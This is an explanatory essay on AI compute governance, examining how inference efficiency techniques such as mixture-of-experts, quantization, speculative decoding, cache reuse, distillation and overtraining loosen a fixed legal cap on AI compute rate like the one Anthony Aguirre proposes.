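# How gains in inference efficiency loosen a fixed cap on AI compute rate

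## What a cap on compute rate limits, and how it can loosen

A compute rate cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations per second that an AI system may perform while it runs. Some people who want AI to remain a tool under human direction have proposed such caps to stop developers from building systems that think far faster or better than humans. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more AI, or more capable AI, over time.

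Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Training is the earlier and much longer computation that sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. A language model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and generates them one after another. Each token takes a fairly predictable number of multiplications and additions. Engineers count these in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measure speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, is rated at close to 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion) in the 16-bit number format common for language models.

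### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes two hard limits on AI compute. The first caps the total compute that goes into any model output at 10^27 FLOP, which in practice mainly restricts training. The second caps a running system at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both are starting values, "adjustable as appropriate", and he would let an international agency lower them. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which his reporting duties begin, with very roughly 1,000 H100s, so the rate cap is equivalent to roughly 100,000. A system running continuously at that cap would take 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, to perform 10^27 operations.

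Aguirre defines an output's compute as the sum of all computations whose results could have changed that output, including those used to train the model. In a series of outputs, the inference compute rate is the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between one output and the next. For a network running steadily, he approximates this rate as the total speed, in FLOP/s, of the cluster that runs it.

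The approximation is much easier to check than the definition, but the two can give very different results. A cluster usually serves many conversations at once. These conversations don't influence each other, so they look like separate series of outputs under the definition, while the approximation attributes the whole cluster's compute to one system. A cluster's rated speed also tends to be higher, often much higher, than the rate at which it does useful arithmetic.

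Aguirre's case for limiting compute is mostly practical. Nobody knows how to write an enforceable limit on what complex software can do, but inspectors can count operations and audit the count. Software crosses borders easily, while advanced chips are scarce and come from a very short supply chain. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority. A limit would therefore need the cooperation of only a handful of companies. Aguirre still calls total compute a "very imperfect" proxy, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He thinks that unless it were quite low, it would probably not prevent general AI strong enough to disrupt society, so he relies on liability and licensing for that.

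He acknowledges that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and that the scheme would provoke objections about privacy and surveillance. Better algorithms might require a lower limit, or might make the amount of compute largely irrelevant, in which case regulators would have to rely on rules about risk or capability instead. In a footnote he cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, he writes, "a computation limit would not be a useful one for very long".

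A cap's loosening rate can be defined as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. A rate of 2.5 compounds to almost 100 over five years. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would then allow what 10^22 would have allowed at the start, and to restore the original restriction, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 10^18. The 2.5 figure illustrates how quickly a fixed cap can loosen, but it is weak evidence about language models in use. It matches the trend that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports for training image classifiers, where the compute needed halved every nine months.

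### The arithmetic of a cap

A simple identity connects the legal number to the work a system can do:

**tasks per second = cap × utilisation ÷ (operations per token × tokens per task)**

The numerator is the number of operations available each second, and the denominator is the number of operations one task takes. Utilisation is the share of the hardware's rated speed that a program achieves. Whether it belongs in the formula depends on how the law defines the cap. We assume for now that the law counts operations actually performed, so the formula doesn't need utilisation.

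*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the standard estimate that a model performs 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token. In many recent models, called mixtures of experts, they are a small share of the total because each token passes through only a few of the model's parts.

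A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. Dividing 10^20 FLOP/s by that figure gives 5×10^8 tokens per second. If each conversation runs at 50 tokens per second, that is enough for ten million conversations at once.

This estimate is an upper limit because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the input grows. Erdil puts the extra compute per token at 4 FLOP times the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the length of the input. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 64 layers and 64 heads of size 128. By Erdil's formula, its attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model at an input of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. Beyond that length, a cap allows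 fewer than half the tokens that the simple estimate gives.

Now suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens, and the developer finds a model half the size that does it equally well, a way to do it in half the tokens, or both.

| Change | FLOP per token | Tokens per task | FLOP per task | Tasks per second under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2×10^11 | 10,000 | 2×10^15 | 50,000 |
| Half the active parameters | 1×10^11 | 10,000 | 1×10^15 | 100,000 |
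| Half the tokens | 2×10^11 | 5,000 | 1×10^15 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1×10^11 | 5,000 | 5×10^14 | 200,000 |

Because the savings multiply, two improvements that each look modest have quadrupled the output while the operator still runs at exactly 10^20 FLOP/s. A regulator who monitors only the compute rate would see no change.

### Rated throughput and performed operations

A law could apply the 10^20 limit either to rated throughput, the highest FLOP/s the hardware can reach on paper, or to the operations the system actually performs. Aguirre's list of possible chip controls includes controls that could limit each. A hardware-enforced list of which chips may connect to which limits the size of a cluster, and so its rated throughput. A licence that expires after a set amount of inference could measure that amount in operations performed.

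This distinction already arises in the regulation of training compute. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts two ways of estimating training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips, the hours they run, their peak speed and their average utilisation, or can calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture. Both methods estimate the operations performed, and each operation counts the same regardless of its numerical precision. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples.

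Inference often runs far below a chip's peak arithmetic rate, particularly while a model is writing. A model can read a prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. But it writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the arithmetic at about two operations per byte of weights read. The version of the H100 with the largest memory can perform about 214 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle.

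Operators close part of the gap by batching, or serving many requests with each pass through the weights. By Erdil's formula, an operator who stores each weight in two bytes would have to serve roughly 210 requests at once on that chip before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Long conversations make this harder because the chip must also read each one's stored context. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) includes a case study in which Nvidia's H20 chip, serving a batch of 64 requests, performs about 11 operations per byte, when it could perform 74. With memory running at 80% of its full speed, the chip uses 12% of its arithmetic capacity.

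The choice of definition can change how much computing a cap allows by a factor of eight or ten from the first day. In the example above, a system at 12% utilisation under a cap on rated throughput could generate 6×10^7 tokens per second, instead of the 5×10^8 possible at full utilisation. Under a cap on performed operations, the same operator could legally run about eight times as many chips.

Whether better serving software loosens the cap also depends on which quantity is capped. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports an extreme case. On a single H100, its new software raised the speed of an audio model called Bagpiper from 53 tokens per second to about 5,700, and utilisation rose from 0.096% to 9.95%. Both increased about a hundredfold, so the operations per token hardly changed. For this model, a cap on rated throughput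 would have loosened by a factor of about 100, while a cap on performed operations would hardly have loosened. The original software handled requests one at a time, and a commercial service would start from something much better. Gains from higher utilisation are also limited because it cannot exceed 100%, so an operator at 12% can improve by at most a factor of about eight. Reductions in operations per token and tokens per task have no such obvious limit.

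Counting performed operations looks like the tighter rule, but it needs a meter that counts the right operations. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, profiled four language models on one H100. By a standard counter, the main matrix layers were on average 92% busy while the models processed new prompts and 9.4% busy while they generated text in batches of up to eight requests. That counter tracks how busy the chip's circuits are, even when they are processing padding. The chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, so a batch of eight requests fills eight rows with real data and leaves 56 as padding. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that in such small batches the counter overstates useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64. A legal definition would have to settle whether arithmetic on padding counts. If it does, operators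 can loosen the cap by filling the empty rows, so the useful work allowed under the cap would again depend on utilisation.

### More of an old capability, or a new one

When operations per task fall fourfold, the operator can choose how to use the freed compute. Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, distinguished two effects of needing less data to train a model. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes fewer resources, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same resources achieve higher performance. Pilz and colleagues later applied this distinction to training compute, and it also applies to a cap on inference, with some adjustment.

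Under a cap, the access effect mostly lets the operator run more copies of a system that was already legal, or finish its work sooner. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which each task takes 100 times the inference compute. A fixed stock of chips can then run only a hundredth as many copies or, somewhat equivalently, the copies work 100 times more slowly.

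Copies and speed are only partly interchangeable, though. Erdil's simplified model gives a top speed of 234 tokens per second for a single conversation with Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, spread over 26 H100s. Beyond that, delays in passing data between chips cancel the benefit of adding more. Running the conversation at this speed takes about 3×10^13 FLOP/s, or one three-millionth of Aguirre's cap. At its starting value, the cap would not slow one person's chat with a model of this size. It would limit very large numbers of copies, very large models, or systems that pursue many lines of work in parallel.

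The performance effect matters more for a law that aims to keep some abilities out of reach, because a rate cap can make a demanding task too slow to be useful. For example, a task that requires 10^25 operations and splits well across chips would take about 28 hours at the cap. If the answer is worthless after a working day, the cap in effect rules the task out. An efficiency gain that cuts the operations by a factor of four would shorten the task to seven hours, and the cap would no longer prevent it.

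An operator can also use the saved compute to have models reason at greater length or make several attempts at a task, which often improves the results. Ord cites an estimate that ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute would. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Until then, the operator can give up some of the extra task volume for better answers by using more tokens per task.

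The two effects are not always distinct. A thousand more copies of a familiar model only do more of what one copy can already do if they work separately, but as a team on one problem they may manage something no single copy could. Aguirre counts large, effective aggregates among the things that would make superintelligent systems dangerous.

A cap also changes who gets ahead and how. In Pilz and colleagues' model, performance depends on algorithmic efficiency and the compute budget, which in turn depends on money and hardware prices. Large investors lead because they can always buy more compute. Once a cap binds, developers can't lawfully increase their compute budgets by spending more or buying cheaper chips. The leading developers would all be at the same limit, and the one that got the most performance from each operation would have the most capable legal AI system.

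## How each efficiency technique changes what a cap allows

Established efficiency techniques change different terms of the identity. Reducing the operations a task needs loosens a cap however the law defines it. Techniques that only keep chips busier loosen a cap on rated throughput but do almost nothing under a cap on performed operations. Speculative decoding makes text appear faster but adds operations.

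### Mixture-of-experts

Each layer of a language model contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, a block of weights that transforms each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer replaces them with many smaller networks, called experts. For every token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model combines their outputs in proportion to those scores and skips the other experts, which reduces the operations per token.

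The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes about 10^10 FLOP. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need 23 times as much.

The gpt-oss-120b model is probably less capable than that dense model, so its design alone probably loosens a cap by less than the factor of 23 that equal capability would give. A dense model applies all its weights to every token, while gpt-oss-120b applies only about 4% of its weights, so each layer does far less computation per token. Each expert also trains on fewer tokens, because it receives only those the router sends it.

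*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models at a small scale, about 85 million parameters. A dense model clearly outperformed every mixture with the same total parameters, but it used roughly 93 times as many operations in its feed-forward layers. A mixture outperformed a dense model that used the same number of operations per token.

A mixture therefore tends to be more capable than a dense model the size of its active part, but less capable than a dense model of its full size. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to work out where in that range mixtures fall. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss (its error in predicting text), divided by the compute a mixture needs. They also trained a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion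 of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture performed slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Because both models processed the same number of tokens, the saving applies to each token and carries over to inference.

That mixture matched a dense model about a third of its total size. If the factor of seven also held for gpt-oss-120b, that model would match a dense one with about 36 billion parameters. This estimate is rough because the leverage depends on the share of experts in use, their size and the training budget. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) argues that a well-designed mixture can even beat a dense model with the same total parameters, data and training compute. But a mixture performs fewer operations per token, so it must process more tokens in training to use the same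 compute.

It is unclear how much further developers can reduce the share of a model's parameters used per token. Beam, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, uses 4.7% (23.4 billion of 501.3 billion), according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Tian and colleagues found that loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank to 0.8%, the lowest they tested. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and reasoning ability may not follow the same trend. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256. More experts steadily improved results on trivia and common-sense questions. On grade-school maths, results improved up to a point and then got worse, and neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time changed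 the pattern. Nakamura and colleagues kept the training data fixed at 125 billion tokens, so more data might move the turning point. Still, their results suggest that developers can't keep shrinking the active share without losing some ability to reason.

Developers can also make a model more capable by adding inactive weights and training it for longer, with only a small increase in operations per token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. Training it took nine times as much compute, but generating each token takes only about 1.4 times as much, so a cap on inference would restrict the two models almost equally.

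Under a cap on rated throughput, the gain from a mixture-of-experts model is harder to realise in full. The chips must hold all the experts in memory, and when a service handles many requests at once, different tokens use different experts. The chips then read most of the weights but use each one for only a few tokens. Keeping an H100 busy takes a batch of roughly 210 requests with a dense model, but about 4,200 with a mixture that uses a twentieth of its weights per token. Consistent with this, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that, among open-weight models, mixtures made up much of the price-performance frontier at moderate and high cost, while dense models gave better value at the cheapest end. They warn that the mixtures in their sample are often newer and may owe part of their advantage to other improvements.

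### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Reflection AI publishes Beam in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, which take up 934 GiB, 469 GiB and about 274 GiB.

To make the 8-bit version, Reflection AI sets a scale for each group of weights by dividing the largest weight by 448, the largest number the format can represent. It then divides every weight in the group by that scale and rounds the result to the nearest available value. For example, if the largest weight is 0.896, the scale is 0.002. A weight of 0.11 becomes 55, which rounds to 56, and the chip later reads it as 0.112. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the 4-bit version uses a separate scale for every 16 weights to keep the rounding errors small.

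Lower precision doesn't change the size of the matrices, so the model performs essentially the same number of multiplications and additions per token. But the chip fetches fewer bytes for each weight, which matters most while the model is writing, and it can do more operations per second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones.

Reflection AI measured the effect on eight Nvidia B300 chips, with every user receiving 50 tokens per second. The 16-bit version produced 211 tokens per second per chip, the 8-bit version 325 and the 4-bit version 882. So the 4-bit version produced 4.2 times as many tokens as the 16-bit version, and a meter of performed operations would have recorded about 4.2 times as many operations per second. Under a cap on performed operations, the operator could do the same work with fewer chips but couldn't lawfully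 do more work.

Under a cap on rated throughput, the effect of quantization depends on which rating the law uses. If the law fixes each chip's rating at its 16-bit throughput, the 4-bit version loosens the cap by a factor of 4.2. If the rating depends on the number format in use, quantization can leave the operator worse off, because switching to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the rating, while Beam's output rose only by a factor of 1.5.

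Models usually lose little quality at 8 bits and a moderate amount at 4. Reflection AI reports that, on the median benchmark, the 8-bit version of Beam keeps 99.9% of the original's score and the 4-bit version keeps 99.0%. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that Qwen3 models can keep more than 99% of their accuracy in the same 4-bit format, while Llama models and models with fewer than 8 billion parameters tend to lose more.

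Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* that quantized reasoning models often write longer chains of thought to reach the same answer, which may not show up in accuracy scores. With Qwen3-30B at 4 bits, the extra length averaged 4% to 14% for three of the four methods they tried and 43% for simple rounding. At 3 bits, it was 19% to 60%. The smaller Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, even though the 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

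Tokens per task is one of the terms in the identity, so if a quantized model writes 4% to 14% more with the same operations per token, it can complete 4% to 13% fewer tasks under a cap on performed operations. Quantization would then slightly tighten the cap. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the same tendency, and the models that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the most. A small model at 3 bits wrote twice as much on a coding test while its score fell from 17.5% to 4.5%.

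A developer can reduce these losses by training the model with the rounding already in place, as OpenAI did for the experts in gpt-oss-120b. Even so, a model that already stores its weights in 4 bits can shrink them by at most another factor of four, to one bit each.

The law would also need a rule for integer operations. The methods that Lian and colleagues tested compress only the weights, and the chip converts them back to 16-bit floating-point numbers before multiplying. Other quantization schemes multiply integers directly. A cap that counts only floating-point operations would not count those multiplications, so switching formats would be a way around the cap.

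### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while a model generates text. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it reads a prompt. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, designed the check so that quality doesn't suffer, because the final text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. The large model accepts a drafted token if it gives the token at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to its own probability for the token divided by the draft model's. After a rejection,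 it samples a replacement from an adjusted distribution.

Suppose the draft model proposes γ tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α, independently of the others. Then:

**expected tokens per pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)**

In speculative decoding, each pass of the large model produces at least one token. It produces a second if the model accepts the first drafted token, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, the average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. If a pass takes no longer than before, text appears about 3.4 times as fast, though the time spent drafting reduces this gain.

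But the large model has to process five positions in that pass, the four drafts and the position that follows them. It processes 5 ÷ 3.36, or about 1.49, positions for every token it keeps, so operations per token rise by about half. A draft model a hundredth the size of the large one adds about another 1%. Speculative decoding therefore lowers the output allowed by a cap on performed operations. Under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the model with 100 billion active parameters would go from 5×10^8 tokens per second to about 3.4×10^8.

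The technique wastes less computation when the draft model's guesses are better. With a 90% chance of acceptance and two drafted tokens, Leviathan and colleagues put the increase in operations at 11%. Practical systems often waste more computation to gain speed. Beam's draft model proposes seven tokens, and the large model keeps an average of 4.38 tokens for every eight positions it checks. That is about 83% more operations per token, not counting the draft model's own. Beam generates text 2.0 to 3.0 times as fast for a single request and 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast with 32 requests at once.

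Those gains loosen a cap on rated throughput, but by less when the chips are already busy. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the technique in vLLM, a widely used serving program. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the speedup fell from 1.73 to 1.21 as the batch grew from 1 request to 128. Some systems draft a branching tree of possible continuations. In one of their tests, the widest tree made the large model check more than seven positions for each token it kept. With 64 requests at once, that tree made generation slower than using no draft.

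*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against combining speculation with large batches. This looks too strict for mixture-of-experts models. In Reflection AI's tests, the draft model still doubled Beam's speed on chat with 128 requests at once, probably because each expert handles only a small part of the batch and memory remains the bottleneck. Newer systems also adjust how many drafted tokens they check based on the load. *Exstill* (2026) cites a result for one of these, DSpark, which raised per-user speed in DeepSeek-V4's serving system by 60% to 85% over single-token drafting without reducing total output.

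An operator under a cap on performed operations would probably switch speculation off for bulk work and keep it for customers who pay for speed. *InferenceX Articles*, a collection from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, cites premium-priced "fast modes" as proof that such customers exist. Speculation also raises the compute rate of a single conversation, because checking five positions in the time of one means about five times as many operations per second. This increase would matter if a regulator applied Aguirre's formal definition, which measures the rate separately for each series of outputs.

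### Stored attention results and sparse attention

For every token it processes, a model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers it uses again when processing later tokens. Serving software keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token. A 1,000-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt would then take about 1.5 million token computations, compared with 2,000 with the cache. The technique is old, and the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token already assumes it.

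More recent gains come from reusing stored results across requests. An AI agent that works on a program for an hour may resend its growing history to the model hundreds of times. If the software has kept the keys and values for the part that hasn't changed, the model only needs to process what is new. Reflection AI replayed 393 recorded coding sessions in which each request contained 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, and about 95% of the input was already stored.

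Reusing stored results from earlier input reduces the number of tokens the model has to process for each task, so it loosens a cap under both definitions. For a request with 90,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token reply, a 95% reuse rate means the model processes 5,500 tokens instead of 91,000, about a seventeenth as many. Attention computation falls by less, because the model still has to compare each new token with all the stored ones.

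Reuse has a limit, since the model still has to process new input and write its reply. In the example, even perfect reuse would reduce the 5,500 tokens only to 1,000. While training Beam on long tasks, Reflection AI found that more than 94% of the input came from storage, yet for much of the run the model still processed more new input than it generated. The stored results also take up a lot of memory. By Liu and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 70B, 90,000 tokens need about 29 gigabytes. Reuse saves nothing on a question with no earlier context.

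The work of attention grows with the length of the input, because the model compares each token with the earlier ones. Sparse attention reduces this work by comparing each token with only some of them. These may be a fixed window of recent tokens, or a selection the model makes using a scoring step that takes less compute than full attention.

Erdil's formula gives a rough estimate of how much sparse attention could save. In Qwen3-32B, generating a token after 100,000 others takes about 2.7×10^11 FLOP, most of it for attention. If each token attended to only 4,096 others, the total would fall to about 7×10^10 FLOP, nearly a fourfold reduction. After 10,000 tokens, the same restriction would save only about 15%. Sparse attention therefore loosens a cap considerably for long documents and long agent sessions, but hardly at all for short chats. It doesn't reduce the rest of the model's computation,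 and any step that scores which tokens to attend to adds some operations back.

The main risk is that the model misses something important in the text it skips. Beam's draft model offers limited evidence that reading only part of the text can be enough. It looks at a window of only 4,096 tokens, but on coding tasks the large model kept 4.2 to 4.6 tokens per pass at input lengths from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, the draft model also receives intermediate results from the large model, which has processed the full text.

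### Serving software

Serving software controls which requests a chip handles together and how the work moves through the hardware. Continuous batching is the standard example. Older systems started a batch of requests together and couldn't start the next batch until the longest reply finished. If four replies run to 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, a chip in such a system reserves 4,000 token places and fills 1,600. With continuous batching, a new request takes the place of each reply as soon as it ends, so nearly all the places stay in use.

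As with the audio model Bagpiper, this raises utilisation without changing the number of operations per token. It therefore loosens a cap on rated throughput but hardly affects a cap on operations performed, unless the meter counts the empty places as work.

Public benchmarks show how much software alone can raise output per chip. In MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, companies submit results on shared tests. In its 6.0 round, Nvidia's partner Nebius ran the model DeepSeek-R1 on the same GB300 hardware that Nvidia had used six months earlier and got 2.77 times the output per chip, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports Nvidia's estimate that this cut the cost of producing tokens by more than 60%.

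Engineers raised output partly by merging small computing steps so that the chips lost less time between them. They also ran and tuned prompt reading and text generation separately, and spread the model's experts over more chips. NAND Research also lists multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which extra parts of the model itself draft the next tokens. This technique adds operations, so the number of operations per second probably rose by more than output did.

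Gains this large seem typical of new hardware and complicated models. In the same MLPerf round, the cloud company Lambda tested the small dense model Llama 3.1 8B on B200 chips and got a result up to 9% better than the previous round's best on identical hardware. Most of the easy software improvements for simple models on familiar chips have apparently been made already.

At the other extreme, some gains come from fixing faults in software. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the InferenceX benchmark, formerly InferenceMAX, continuously tests publicly available software because companies often tune their submissions to one-off benchmarks. On AMD's MI355X chip, SemiAnalysis recorded a 7.7-fold rise in output from the model Kimi K2.5 in 25 days, after programmers fixed how vLLM selected the attention code for that chip. Programmers can fix a given fault only once, so projecting such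 a jump forward as a yearly rate would be a mistake. Still, a cap on rated throughput set just before the fix would have loosened nearly eightfold within a month.

### Faster matrix multiplication

The operation counts so far assume that software multiplies matrices in the ordinary way, which takes about 2n³ operations for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method that splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using the same method for the block multiplications makes the count grow roughly as n^2.81. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI had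 published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. The November paper adds the proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

Whether this loosens a cap depends on the constant multiplier in the operation count, because the exponent only describes how the count grows as matrices get larger. Large models contain matrices with several thousand rows and columns, and for n = 8,192, n³ is about 860 times n^2.25. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ operations, so it still needs fewer at this size if the new method's constant is above about 1,700. Earlier methods with exponents well below Strassen's had constants so large that nobody uses them in practice.

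The shape of the matrices limits the saving further. To generate text, a model multiplies a large square matrix of weights by a thin one, with one row for each token in the batch. For a batch of B tokens, software could cut the weights into B-by-B blocks and apply the fast method to each. Even if the fast method had the same constant factor as the ordinary one, this would reduce the computation by a factor of only B^0.75, which is about 5 for a batch of 8 and 64 for a batch of 256. A single request, which is a batch of one, would gain nothing. In a mixture-of-experts model, the saving would be smaller still because each expert sees only part of the batch.

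Because the constant is unknown and the matrices are so thin, a lower exponent alone is no reason to expect fewer operations at the sizes that models use today. Strassen's method is a more realistic candidate, at least for reading long prompts, where all the matrices are large. Applying it once removes about an eighth of the operations, but it requires more data movement and makes rounding errors slightly larger. If someone found a fast method with a small constant, it would reduce operations per token and loosen a cap under either definition. A regulator who calculated operations from the model's architecture would miss the saving.

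### The techniques under each kind of cap

The table assumes that a cap on rated throughput uses each chip's 16-bit rating.

| Technique | Term it changes | Cap on performed operations | Cap on rated throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Fewer operations per token | Loosens, about sevenfold in the test by Tian and colleagues | Loosens, but by less unless batches are very large |
| Quantization | Higher utilisation, sometimes more tokens per task | Doesn't loosen, and may tighten slightly | Loosens, 4.2-fold for Beam at 4 bits |
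| Speculative decoding | More operations per token, higher utilisation | Tightens, with about 1.5 times the operations per token in the worked example | Loosens, typically 1.2-fold to 3-fold |
| Reuse of stored attention results | Fewer tokens to process per task | Loosens where requests repeat earlier text | Loosens where requests repeat earlier text |
| Sparse attention | Fewer operations per token on long inputs | Loosens, nearly fourfold at 100,000 tokens in the worked example | Loosens on long inputs |
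| Serving software | Higher utilisation | Hardly changes, unless the meter counts padding | Loosens, from 9% to 2.8-fold in six months on MLPerf |
| Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 | Fewer operations per token in theory | No known gain at the sizes models use | No known gain at the sizes models use |

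## Small models that match much larger predecessors

Developers can also cut operations per token by training a smaller model to do a larger one's work. If the smaller model has a tenth of the active parameters and does the same tasks equally well in the same number of tokens, it loosens a cap roughly tenfold under either definition. The extra work is in training, which a cap on inference doesn't limit. Developers mostly use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and overtraining, which trains a small model on far more text than they would use if they only had to pay for training. They often combine the two.

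### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model processes text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, processes the same text, and the software adjusts the smaller model, the student, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

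Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the coffee into a" and continues with "mug". Ordinary training treats "mug" as the right answer and every other word as equally wrong. A teacher might give 50% to "cup", 35% to "mug" and almost nothing to "sock", so the student learns from one sentence which other words would have fitted. For each position, the software minimises

**loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)**

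where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The student receives none of the teacher's weights. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still train the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text. Each token then carries less information than it would with the probabilities, but the answers can include whole chains of reasoning.

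Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained student and teacher models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They could predict a student's error to within about 1% from the student's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its teacher's error. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on that error. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which students got worse because the teacher's predictions were too hard for them to imitate. The strongest available teacher may therefore not be the best one for a very small model.

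Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer must train a teacher for a single student, spending all the compute on ordinary training gives a better small model than distillation does. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or has other uses, provided the student's training compute is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Large AI companies usually meet the first condition because they already train large models to sell.

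### Overtraining

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a given amount of training compute, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter.

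A developer who wants cheaper inference can choose a smaller N and make up for it with a larger D. If both exponents are 0.35, which is close to published estimates, the two fractions are equal at the training-optimal size, and the formula gives the following ways to reach the same loss.

| Model size | Training tokens | Training compute | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
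| One half | 2.5 times | 1.25 times | One half |
| One third | 6 times | 2 times | One third |
| One quarter | 16 times | 4 times | One quarter |

Halving a model's size takes little extra training compute, but further reductions quickly take much more. Below about a seventh of the training-optimal size, no amount of training text lets the smaller model match the original, because the loss term for model size alone exceeds the original model's total reducible loss. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by De Vries that puts this critical size higher, at around 30% of the optimum.

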